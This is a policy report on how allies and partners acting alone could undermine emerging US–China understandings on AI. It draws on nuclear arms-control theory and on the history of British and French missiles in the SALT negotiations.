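# How unilateral moves by allies can derail great-power agreements on AI

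## The US–China talks on AI and the states around them

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their governments have occasionally discussed its dangers. Many other states have a stake in these talks. Japan, the Netherlands, Israel, Pakistan and others build AI systems, buy them, supply parts for them or fit them to weapons, and each of these four has close security ties with Washington or Beijing. Such a state could upset a US–China agreement by acting alone. Negotiators of nuclear agreements faced this problem several times during and after the Cold War.

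No ally has yet derailed an AI agreement between the United States and China, and there is not much to derail. By early December 2026 the two governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for warnings, and their leaders had made statements of principle, but neither government had published a signed agreement on AI. The argument that an ally could derail one therefore rests on analogy with nuclear diplomacy and on how companies and states build and trade AI.

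### Basic terms

Arms control means agreements between rivals that limit the weapons they hold or how they may use them. Nonproliferation aims to stop a weapon, or the knowledge and materials for making it, from reaching more states or groups. Both usually depend on verification, which lets each party check that the other keeps an agreement through means such as the satellites, inspectors and data exchanges used in nuclear treaties. Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced on AI includes verification. But Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

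Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers often measure it by the number of operations in a training run. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run using its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) use the looser term "open source" and point out that users can alter such models without the developer's knowledge, which makes the original safeguards hard to maintain. They add that almost all Chinese models are open source. Two governments could therefore agree to restrict an open-weight model and still be unable to recall the copies already running in third countries.

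### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander think it went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, instead describes the exchanges as professional and constructive.

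That November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was not a legal agreement. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. The statement also does not specify whose nuclear weapons it covers. Britain and France, which are allied to the United States, and North Korea, which is allied to China, also have nuclear weapons but took no part in the statement.

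After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the planned second round never reached the agenda, and the dialogue lapsed. It revived with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors. That is nonproliferation rather than arms control, as defined above, because it restricts neither government. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue.

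The ministry announced only talks, according to the statement quoted by Fudan University, and Bessent was describing a protocol that the two sides had not yet written. Some news aggregators misreported this as a signed AI pact.

On 24 September a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first in that forum, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent, who had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week, said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Holding the dialogue in a trade forum fits poorly with the advice of MacCarthy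 and Schonander, who want safety talks kept separate from the dispute over chip sales to China.

Trump took a quite different position in public. Two days before he received Xi at the White House, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of the visit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Roytburg took the contrast as an early sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy do not fully match.

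The results of Xi's visit came out on 26 September. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American statement covered the same two points, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. These results are the best established because both governments announced them. The two countries also promised at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but it concerns military crises in general and was still unsigned in September.

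The two accounts differ even on what to call the technology. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House said that both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred label. Xinhua's bulletin of the same week uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

As Bessent describes the incident channel, a government whose own models were involved in a serious incident could quickly warn the other. The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a government should report it. Such a hotline can be useful with few written rules if both governments know what to report, but in mid-November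 2026 there was no public sign that they did.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, expected the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen to advance the new dialogue, in which the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models. It is uncertain whether the November round then took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. Neither the official Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's later remarks, as reported by Reuters, mention a session. The leaders did discuss AI on 19 November, but the September announcement had promised an exchange between experts.

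### The Shenzhen understanding

On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". In the same interview, he also described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent is the only source in the record for this claim. Reuters carried the interview, which also appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

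Read strictly, the first version would cover even a single drone choosing a single target, while the second would cover only major operations. Bessent did not say what counts as major, nor did he define involvement. It might mean that a person approves each strike, can call one off, or only gave the order to begin. Under the loosest of these standards, an army could let its weapons choose their own targets for hours.

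The Chinese accounts neither confirm nor contradict him. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. The longer Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), has the same sentence on AI and does not mention its military use either. Both reports say that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which might one day include a clause on AI, though neither report says so.

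An omission from a readout is weak evidence, because governments often leave things out of these texts, and Xi's general phrase is compatible with what Bessent described. But what happened with the label in September is a reason for caution. The White House had announced a shared vocabulary, yet in the Chinese-language report from Shenzhen "super intelligence" appears only where the reporters summarise Trump, while Xi continues to speak of artificial intelligence. An American account may overstate what China would say it has agreed to. Trump's own remarks in Shenzhen do little to clarify the matter. He warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that more than a week after the meeting neither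 side had explained how the military understanding would work. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which is the next chance to put something in writing.

The Shenzhen understanding is best treated as an oral commitment reported by only one side. Bessent did not mention allies in his account of it. If an American or Chinese ally sent autonomous weapons into battle, neither Washington nor Beijing could cite a rule from the understanding as he described it.

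### Allies, partners and unilateral moves

An ally, in the sense used here, is a state that a defence treaty binds to a great power. A partner works closely with a great power on security without a mutual defence treaty. Everyday speech often runs the two together, and politicians call Israel an American ally as a matter of course, but the difference bears on how much a great power has promised and how much it can demand. A third party is any state outside a two-party agreement, whether it is an ally, a partner or neither. The main ties look like this:

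| Great power | Allies, with the year of the treaty | Partners (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NATO members, among them Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands (1949); Australia (1951); the Philippines (1951); South Korea (1953); Thailand (1954); Japan (1960) | Israel, Taiwan, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates |
| China | North Korea (1961) | Pakistan, Russia, Iran |

Taiwan is a partner of the United States in practice, but Washington does not recognise it as a state and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. At Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan in the same conversation as AI. Russia is a great power in its own right, and nobody thinks Beijing directs it. North Korea has a defence treaty with China and, since 2024, another with Russia, so China is not the only power it can turn to.

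The United States has more than thirty treaty allies, several of them rich countries with AI industries or a place in the chip trade. China has one. Under an AI agreement between the two, Beijing might therefore hold the actions of many more states against Washington than Washington could hold against Beijing. China's influence rests on looser ties. Roytburg reports that in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member countries, including Pakistan as a founder, but no major Western democracies. Membership does not make a country China's ally, or even its partner in the sense used above.

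A country can take a position similar to China's on AI without speaking for China. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister asked that humans keep "judgment and control" over AI, much as Xi did in Washington the next day. Pakistan also warned the Council against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". A state that depends on others for chips and models has its own reasons to dislike a great-power deal that restricts access to them.

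In this report, a unilateral move is an action that a third party takes without direction from the great power it is linked to. (The term often describes a great power acting without consulting its allies.) Suppose South Korea let a weapon fire without human approval during a border clash. If Seoul had made that choice alone, it would be a unilateral move by an ally. If American commanders had ordered it, the United States itself would have gone against what Bessent described. Chinese officials might not be able to tell the two cases apart, at least for the first few days.

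How much such a move could disrupt the US–China dialogue depends on what the dialogue becomes, and MacCarthy and Schonander describe a range of views among American specialists on what it should become. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo envisions a crisis-management mechanism with red lines that would cover, among other things, the use of AI by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think both goals are too ambitious. They prefer regular exchanges between experts, after which each country independently takes the precautions it judges sensible. They call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan.

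Their modest version would be hard for an ally to wreck. Neither government would be restraining itself in return for the other's restraint, so neither could say that an ally's conduct had released it from a promise. McGuire's version would be much easier to wreck, because a limit on American and Chinese models loses much of its point once a company in a third country trains a stronger one. The incident channel lies somewhere between the two. Bessent spoke of each side giving warning about its own models. If a model built in France or South Korea caused damage in China, and officials in Beijing mistook it for an American attack, it is not clear that anyone in Washington would have the duty or the information to correct them.

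## How a third party's action changes a two-party bargain

A government keeps an arms agreement for as long as it thinks the agreement serves it better than the alternatives. An outside state's action can change that judgement by shifting the balance of power between the two parties, by changing what one party believes about the other's good faith, or by making the deal harder to defend at home, even if both leaders still want it. One action can have all three effects, but each calls for a different remedy, so it helps to consider them separately. In what follows, A and B are the two parties, and C is an ally of A.

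### The balance of power

In this invented example, an agreement caps A and B at 100 units each; a unit could be a missile or a large AI data centre. B expects that in a crisis most of C's forces would serve A, so it counts each of C's units as 0.8 of one of A's and will tolerate a combined total of up to 130 for A and C. C starts with 20 units and grows by half each year. B therefore faces a total of 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 116 at the signing, 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 124 a year later and 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 136 the year after that. The last total exceeds B's limit, so the deal fails in year two even though A has stayed within its cap.

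The result depends heavily on the weight:

| Weight B gives to C | Total at signing | Total in year 1 | Total in year 2 | Deal fails in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 120 | 130 | 145 | year 2 |
| 0.8 | 116 | 124 | 136 | year 2 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 115 | 122.5 | year 3 |
| 0.2 | 104 | 106 | 109 | year 5 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | never |

Satellites may be able to count C's units, but they cannot measure the weight, which is a guess about what C would do in a war. A has reason to guess low and will insist that C makes its own decisions, while B has reason to guess high and will treat C's forces as effectively A's. Soviet negotiators took B's position in the SALT I talks on strategic missiles, where they wanted British and French submarines counted on the American side. In the example, A could preserve the deal by cutting its own force to 94 units in year two, but it would have to cut to 76 by year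 three. Few governments would disarm that quickly to offset the forces of an ally they do not control.

Zagare (2021) shows the damage another way in *Multilateral Arms Races*, using a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each state does better by arming, yet all three are better off if none arms than if all do. If none arms, each receives a payoff of 1. A state that arms alone gets 4/3 and leaves the other two with 1/3 each. If two arm, they get 2/3 each and the third gets −1/3. If all three arm, each gets 0.

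Suppose now that C arms regardless. A and B still do better by restraining themselves together (1/3 each) than by joining the race (0). But their deal is more fragile, because cheating still gains an extra 1/3, while the payoff a cheater loses if the deal then collapses has dropped from 1 to 1/3. Zagare's three states are all potential enemies. If C is instead A's ally, B bears most of the loss and is more likely than A to leave the deal.

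This fragility would affect limits on AI models, such as those McGuire wants, far more than it would affect a channel for warnings. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study chips that could prove how their owners have used them, and expect most real policy goals to require some assurance that every relevant actor keeps the rules.

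### Beliefs about good faith

C's action may be too small to matter militarily and still alarm B, because B cannot see who ordered it. Take another invented case. Before anything happens, B thinks there is a 0.2 chance that A is secretly using C to get round the agreement. If A is doing so, B would expect a certain move from C, say a weapons test, with a probability of 0.9. If A is not, C might still make the move for its own reasons, with a probability of 0.3. Then the test takes place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

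0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

B's suspicion has more than doubled. Whether the deal survives depends on what B stands to gain or lose. If B gains 1 from the agreement when A is honest and loses 2 when A is cheating, B should stay only while it thinks the chance that A is cheating is below one third. Its suspicion is now higher than that, so B leaves, even though it still thinks A is more likely innocent than guilty.

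A can try to lower B's suspicion again. A denial does nothing if A would issue it whether or not it was guilty. A step that requires A to give something up is more persuasive. Suppose A suspends arms deliveries to C, and B believes that an innocent A would do this with a probability of 0.9 and a guilty one with a probability of 0.5. B's suspicion falls to about 0.29, just low enough for B to stay in the agreement. Similarly, a message over the US–China incident channel would be reassuring only to the extent that a guilty government would have sent a different one.

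A great power's control over an ally can make the ally's unilateral moves more damaging to a bargain. Kydd and Walter, in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), modelled how extremists wreck peace talks and applied the model to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They found that violence is most likely to succeed when the side it targets believes the moderates on the other side are strong, because the public then assumes that the moderates could have stopped it. In the example above, if A had firm control over C, an honest A would prevent most such moves. If the chance of the move without A's involvement is 0.1 instead of 0.3, B's suspicion of A rises to 0.69. By analogy, Chinese officials might infer more about Washington's intentions from a Japanese violation than American officials would infer about Beijing's from a North Korean one, if both think Washington has more control over its ally.

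B could settle the question by looking inside A's programme, and in practice this is where arms control often breaks down. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model in which one state may arm and another monitors it. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the state that could arm will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a programme that has not yet succeeded, and k is the programme's cost. G is what the cheat gains from the new weapons, compared with what it would receive if caught and punished. S is the surplus the deal creates, and so the most the other side can offer as a reward and then take away. Better monitoring raises the left-hand side. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to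 attack it. Past a certain level of openness, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If that level is below the one needed to deter cheating, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how the trade-off can mislead the monitoring side. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. American intelligence took the lack of evidence of weapons programmes as skilful concealment, but Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

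The model has only two states, but C could affect it in several ways. If C arms, the surplus S may shrink, as in Zagare's game. If A can move forbidden work to C's territory, where inspectors in A will not find it, τ falls. B may then ask for access to C as well, but C has military secrets of its own.

### Support at home

A leader who trusts the other side may still be unable to keep a promise. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a game played at two tables at once. A leader negotiates with foreign counterparts at one table (Level I) and must win over legislators, officials, interest groups and the public at the other (Level II). A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would gain approval at home. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap, and a third party's action can shrink either of them.

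In the United States the effect can be abrupt, because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. If 70 of the 100 senators favour a treaty and an ally's action turns four of them against it, the remaining 66 are one too few. An informal understanding like the one Bessent described after Shenzhen needs no such vote. But Putnam used "ratification" loosely, for any process at home that a leader needs to endorse or carry out a deal, and did not limit it to democracies. In 1930, for instance, Japan's constitution was read as giving the armed forces a special say over the London Naval Treaty. By the same reasoning, a Chinese leader would need the army and the Party leadership to at least accept a deal.

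Allies can also appeal directly to the domestic actors A's leaders must bargain with. Putnam used the term "reverberation" for the way foreign messages can win over the undecided and encourage those who are outnumbered at home. He thought it was more likely between countries with close relations, though probably less frequent in military matters than in economic ones. A public protest from Tokyo may therefore sway Congress when an assurance from Beijing would not. Pressure from an adversary can even backfire. If B demands that A punish C, A's legislators may side with C, making it harder for A to accept the sacrifice that would have calmed B.

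Putnam distinguishes deliberate cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader breaks a promise because supporters at home refuse to honour it. The other party may not be able to tell the difference, and it loses the benefit of the deal either way.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role, arguing that it obstructs arms control only because the trade-off over inspections is usually so severe that neither side will accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. If they are right, better verification would satisfy most domestic critics. It would help less with a third party, because B's hawks would learn little about C's actions from even perfect inspection of A.

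### Why allies act alone

An agreement between rivals can itself provoke an ally's move. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) argues that states in an alliance fear both entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a conflict they do not want, and abandonment, in which the ally fails them when they need it. Backing an ally firmly eases the fear of abandonment but makes entrapment likelier, because the ally may become more aggressive. If A comes to terms with B, C may wonder whether A would still fight for it and may start to build weapons of its own, which would upset B.

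Fear of losing allies can also keep a great power from conciliating a rival. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, understood that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were alarming Germany. According to Snyder, he could do little to reassure Germany because he was afraid that France and Russia would then abandon Britain. Snyder thought this fear was weaker in a world with two superpowers, because each depends less on any one ally and can conciliate the other more freely. The United States today relies on firms in allied and partner countries for parts of its chip supply, so it may be less free to conciliate a rival than Snyder's superpowers were.

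Reassuring the third party may discourage it from acting alone, but it can create other problems. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes how Washington kept modernising its nuclear forces while it negotiated limits with Moscow, partly to convince nervous allies that it would still defend them. This gave the allies less reason to build their own bombs, but it also fed the technology race that many arms control theorists had hoped the treaties would stop. A well-protected ally also does not always behave cautiously. Banka, in *Dangerous allies*, describes critics' charge that American protection emboldens Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to provoke Russia.

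Allies also have enemies of their own. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, China shelled Quemoy and Matsu, islands held by Taiwan, which was then an American treaty ally. Washington had kept its commitment vague so that Taipei could not pull it into a war. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* recounts how little this vagueness helped once the shelling began. Snyder had identified the underlying problem, which is that a vague commitment gives a great power leverage over its ally but a firm one gives it leverage over its enemy.

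The record gives some reason not to exaggerate the danger. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no case in which an American commitment emboldened an ally or partner to behave aggressively and the United States then fought a war to defend it. Looser pressures, such as concern for its reputation among allies, did contribute to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. But this finding concerns war, and an arms agreement is easier to upset. A weapons test or an export contract might be enough.

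Profit and status are more ordinary motives. In one version of Zagare's game, a state that holds back gives up 1 unit and produces 2 units of benefit, which all three states share equally. A state that holds back alone gets only 2/3 of a unit in return, so it is worse off than if nobody had held back. Similarly, an ally whose companies would lose a large export market under a ban would bear that whole loss while sharing the benefit with everyone. As for status, Cameron reports that both signatories and opponents of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) worried about a superpower "condominium", or joint rule by Washington and Moscow. Governments that signed wanted some sign that they had not simply accepted a second-class position.

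A state can act on any of these motives without wanting the great powers' agreement to fail, but a spoiler wants it to fail. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, used the word for leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. By his definition, spoilers exist only once there is a peace process to spoil. He divided them by their aims. A "limited" spoiler wants something specific, such as security for its followers, and peacemakers may be able to accommodate it. A "total" spoiler wants all the power and will accept no compromise. A "greedy" spoiler expands or reduces its aims depending on the losses and risks involved.

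Stedman wrote about civil wars, and an ally that objects to an arms treaty is seldom violent, but his scheme is still useful for diagnosing why the ally objects. If C builds weapons because it fears abandonment, a firmer guarantee may satisfy it, but if C believes that any settlement with B is a mortal threat, the same guarantee may only give it more freedom to act. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* applies the term "spoiler" to governments as well as armed groups, and adds that spoilers do not necessarily doom a peace process.

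### Telling a cause from a pretext

Governments that want to leave an agreement have good reason to blame someone else. Putnam pointed out that a negotiator may pass off a deliberate defection as an involuntary one, and that the other side and later analysts may struggle to tell the two apart. An ally's misconduct can provide the excuse. Four questions help to separate a cause from a pretext: what came first, what officials said in private, whether something else would have ended the deal anyway, and what happened once the obstacle was gone.

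Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If B had already drafted its withdrawal before C acted, C's action did not prompt the decision, though B may have expected C's programme and reacted to it early. If B drafted its withdrawal afterwards, C's action may still not be the cause, since a government may wait for a convenient incident.

Private records are better evidence, though they usually take decades to appear. Putnam's research shows how much they can differ from the public account. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, appeared to give in to foreign demands to stimulate the economy. Only his closest advisers suspected that he favoured the policy and "let himself be pushed" into it. Nobody outside the two governments has comparable records of the US–China talks on AI, so any early verdict on why those talks stalled would rest on weaker evidence.

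A historian who blames an ally for a failed treaty has to rule out other sufficient causes, usually starting with inspections. Coe and Vaynman find that the trade-off between transparency and security played a part in virtually every Cold War arms negotiation, so the historian has to show that the two main parties could have agreed on how to verify the treaty. The historian also has to show that both parties wanted a treaty, a condition that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts ahead of all the technical questions.

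The closest thing to an experiment is a case in which an obstacle to an agreement was removed. In the mid-1960s the United States was considering a "multilateral force", a NATO fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several nations, partly to meet West Germany's demand for a nuclear role. The plan stood in the way of a nonproliferation treaty with Moscow. In the second half of 1966 Washington quietly dropped it, and the Soviet Union stopped pressing for an explicit ban on NATO's other nuclear-sharing arrangements. Cameron writes that the treaty then became easier to reach, which suggests that the plan had been a real obstacle. The case is not a clean experiment, however, because by his account fresh signs that India was moving towards a bomb persuaded both superpowers to compromise. They may therefore have removed the obstacle because they already wanted the treaty more.

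The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows why a government's official reason for leaving an agreement should not be treated as conclusive. The treaty had banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When the United States left it in August 2019, officials cited Russian violations. Zagare thinks the main target was China, which was not a party and was building up missiles that the treaty prevented Washington from matching in Asia. In his view, China's build-up was a real cause of the withdrawal, but the Russian violations were more convenient to cite. He points out that the Trump administration was soon pushing for a three-way agreement with Russia and China. Some critics suspected that this proposal was meant to undermine New START, the remaining US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

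Even a careful test can mislead if its cases are unrepresentative. Failures produce memoirs, inquiries and books, while an agreement that survives an ally's move may leave little to write about. If allies disturbed twenty agreements and four collapsed, the true failure rate would be one in five. But if historians studied all four failures and only four of the sixteen survivals, half of the cases in the literature would be failures.

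According to Cameron, American and Soviet officials reached an implicit bargain in their exchanges over the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, under which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. This success is easy to overlook because much of the bargain never appeared in the treaty's text, and historians had to reconstruct it.

Putnam observed that negotiators may abandon a deal before any vote because they expect it to fail at home. They may also abandon one because they expect an ally to wreck it. These failures are hard to see because an agreement that nobody proposed leaves even less evidence than one that quietly survived.

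## British, French and German missiles in US–Soviet talks

From 1970 to 1987, American and Soviet negotiators argued over how far British and French nuclear missiles should count as American. This was a real version of the weight in the invented example above.

### Submarines in SALT I

The first agreement on strategic missiles, the Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972, froze American and Soviet launchers for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces the text and the statements the two delegations exchanged. The Soviet Union could have up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers, and the United States up to 44 with 710. The agreement set no limit on British or French submarines.

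On 17 May, nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov tried to have the allies' missile submarines counted in the agreement. He accepted in a statement that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 such submarines with 800 launchers. Of these, 41 submarines and 656 launchers were American, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. Britain had four submarines with 16 launchers each. The other five must have been French, although France had only one in service, so Semenov was apparently allowing for submarines that France had yet to put into service.

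He added that the Soviet Union would have the right to a matching increase if the allies went beyond the number they had in service or under construction at the signing. He was claiming what is now called an escalator clause, which lets a party exceed its limit when an outsider's build-up threatens it. Even on these terms, he argued, the agreement only partly offset the Soviet disadvantage at sea. He wanted later talks to close the American submarine bases abroad, at Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain.

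Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied on 24 May that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations" in the Soviet statement. Smith and Semenov repeated their positions on the day of the signing. The Soviet statement therefore did not bind the United States. If Britain or France had built more, Moscow's agreed remedy would have been the ordinary exit clause, which let either party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

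The question never came up. Britain and France had four missile submarines each in 1975, according to *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025), a report for the PIR Center in Moscow that began as a master's thesis. Their total of eight was one fewer than Semenov had allowed for. The United States also stayed at 41 boats instead of building up to 44, which kept the Western total within his figure of 50.

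### Whose missiles were they?

Britain's nuclear force was partly independent of the United States. Under the Nassau Agreement of 1962, Britain bought American Polaris missiles, put its own warheads on them and assigned them to NATO's supreme commander in a crisis, but no captain could fire without the prime minister's authority. Britain could rely on American logistics because the two navies used similar missiles, according to an American government paper of about 1975 published by the National Security Archive. Zubenko reports that the United States even blocked Britain from replying when the French navy asked how to manage living conditions aboard its new submarines.

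France built its own missiles and warheads and kept its forces outside NATO's military command, so the United States had little ability to limit them. It also had little desire to. In 1973 President Richard Nixon said the United States had an interest in France and Britain having independent nuclear capabilities, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*.

Britain and France wanted Soviet leaders to believe that they might fire when the United States would not. British officials spoke of a separate centre of decision in Europe, and the French strategist André Beaufre argued that a third nuclear power would restrain the other two. The more convincing these arguments were, the less reason Soviet leaders had to treat British and French missiles as an extension of the American force. But a British missile could destroy Moscow whether or not it was under American orders, so the missiles'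 independence did not settle whether the Soviet Union deserved compensation for them.

Neither Britain nor France would join the talks. Zubenko lists their reasons: their forces were small and still growing, they feared having to fit their war plans to American ones, and the Soviet Union wanted Washington to stop helping them with nuclear technology. A limit that seemed generous to a superpower might have kept a small force from growing large enough to survive a first strike.

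### Kissinger's private view and the equal totals of SALT II

As American officials prepared for a second agreement, the White House's *Talking Points* (1974), written for a National Security Council meeting on 7 October, warned that Moscow would object to equal totals because they ignored the nuclear forces of America's allies. The Soviets would also bring up their need for weapons against China and "forward-based systems", meaning American nuclear aircraft and other weapons stationed near Soviet territory.

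The objections came on 25 October, when Secretary of State Henry Kissinger met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in the Kremlin. The minutes are filed with the reports that Scowcroft (1974) passed on to President Gerald Ford in *Memorandum for the President*. Brezhnev proposed ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,000 for the United States. That evening his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked for compensation for forward bases and for the forces of third countries. Kissinger answered that he was not asking for compensation for Moscow's allies, and Gromyko replied that those allies had no such weapons.

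Gromyko said that Britain had five or six missile submarines, and Kissinger assured him that it had four. Kissinger then admitted that the argument about Britain and France "has validity", though he rejected it for China and India, which he thought equally dangerous to both superpowers. Later that evening he belittled the allied force, saying that the British and French had 112 missiles between them and that a single new American Trident submarine would carry twice as many warheads as both countries together. He added that France would survive for "exactly six minutes" in a general war.

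In private he was more sympathetic. Zubenko quotes a memorandum to Ford from the weeks before the Vladivostok summit, in which Kissinger found it difficult to see how Moscow could ignore missiles that were "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them". He had no need to flatter the Soviet position in a secret paper for his own president, so this is good evidence that he thought the concern was real, though not that he thought the Soviet demands were fair.

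After the October talks, Brezhnev offered equal totals of 2,400 by 1985 but wanted the Americans to stay at 2,200 until then, citing the allies' submarine missiles. He was asking for 200 extra launchers to offset 112 missiles. The mismatch was even greater in payload. Zubenko's figures for 1975 imply that British and French submarine missiles could together carry about 387,000 pounds, less than 3 per cent of the 14 million pounds that the White House paper gives for Soviet missiles.

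In *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)*, Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt sent him the briefing for Ford's trip to Vladivostok in November. According to the briefing, a limit of 2,200 would have almost no effect on American weapons programmes in the near term. But the United States would appear inferior for several years and would have set a precedent by acknowledging "the principle of counting Allied forces".

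The allies' missiles got little attention at the summit. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brezhnev recalls that he and Kissinger had already agreed to leave the forward-based systems aside. When he brought them up again, his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, prompted him to mention third countries too. Brezhnev later remarked of France that "it is us and not you whom French missiles can reach". Ford explained that Congress and the public would accept only equal numbers. Brezhnev then suggested 2,400 launchers each, and the Ford Library's *Fact Sheet on Vladivostok SALT Negotiations* gives that figure as the agreed limit. The British government welcomed the result, which did not limit British forces.

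Moscow gave up little by accepting equal totals. In October the White House had expected the Soviet Union to keep about 2,500 missiles and bombers and thought the United States could manage with about 2,000. A common limit of 2,400 was therefore slightly below the expected Soviet total and well above what the United States thought it needed. Kissinger thought the United States could reach 2,400 by building more submarines and bombers, but until it did, Moscow would have more missiles and bombers even without a clause about Britain or France.

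Zubenko suspects that Moscow used the allied missiles partly as leverage to protect the Backfire, a bomber that could reach the United States if refuelled in flight. Council minutes in the Ford Library are consistent with this idea but do not prove it. They record the American belief that the Soviets had accepted equal totals that excluded both the Backfire and the American forward-based systems, but they do not describe a trade of one for the other.

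Zubenko concludes that the Soviet demand was often a bargaining tool, which is more credible coming from a Moscow institute that might be expected to take the demand at face value. But she also interviewed Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation in the later START I talks on long-range weapons. He told her that Moscow had given up on bringing Britain and France into the negotiations, but that its military always allowed for their arsenals when working out which ceilings it could accept. On his account, the two sides settled the issue without covering those arsenals in the treaty.

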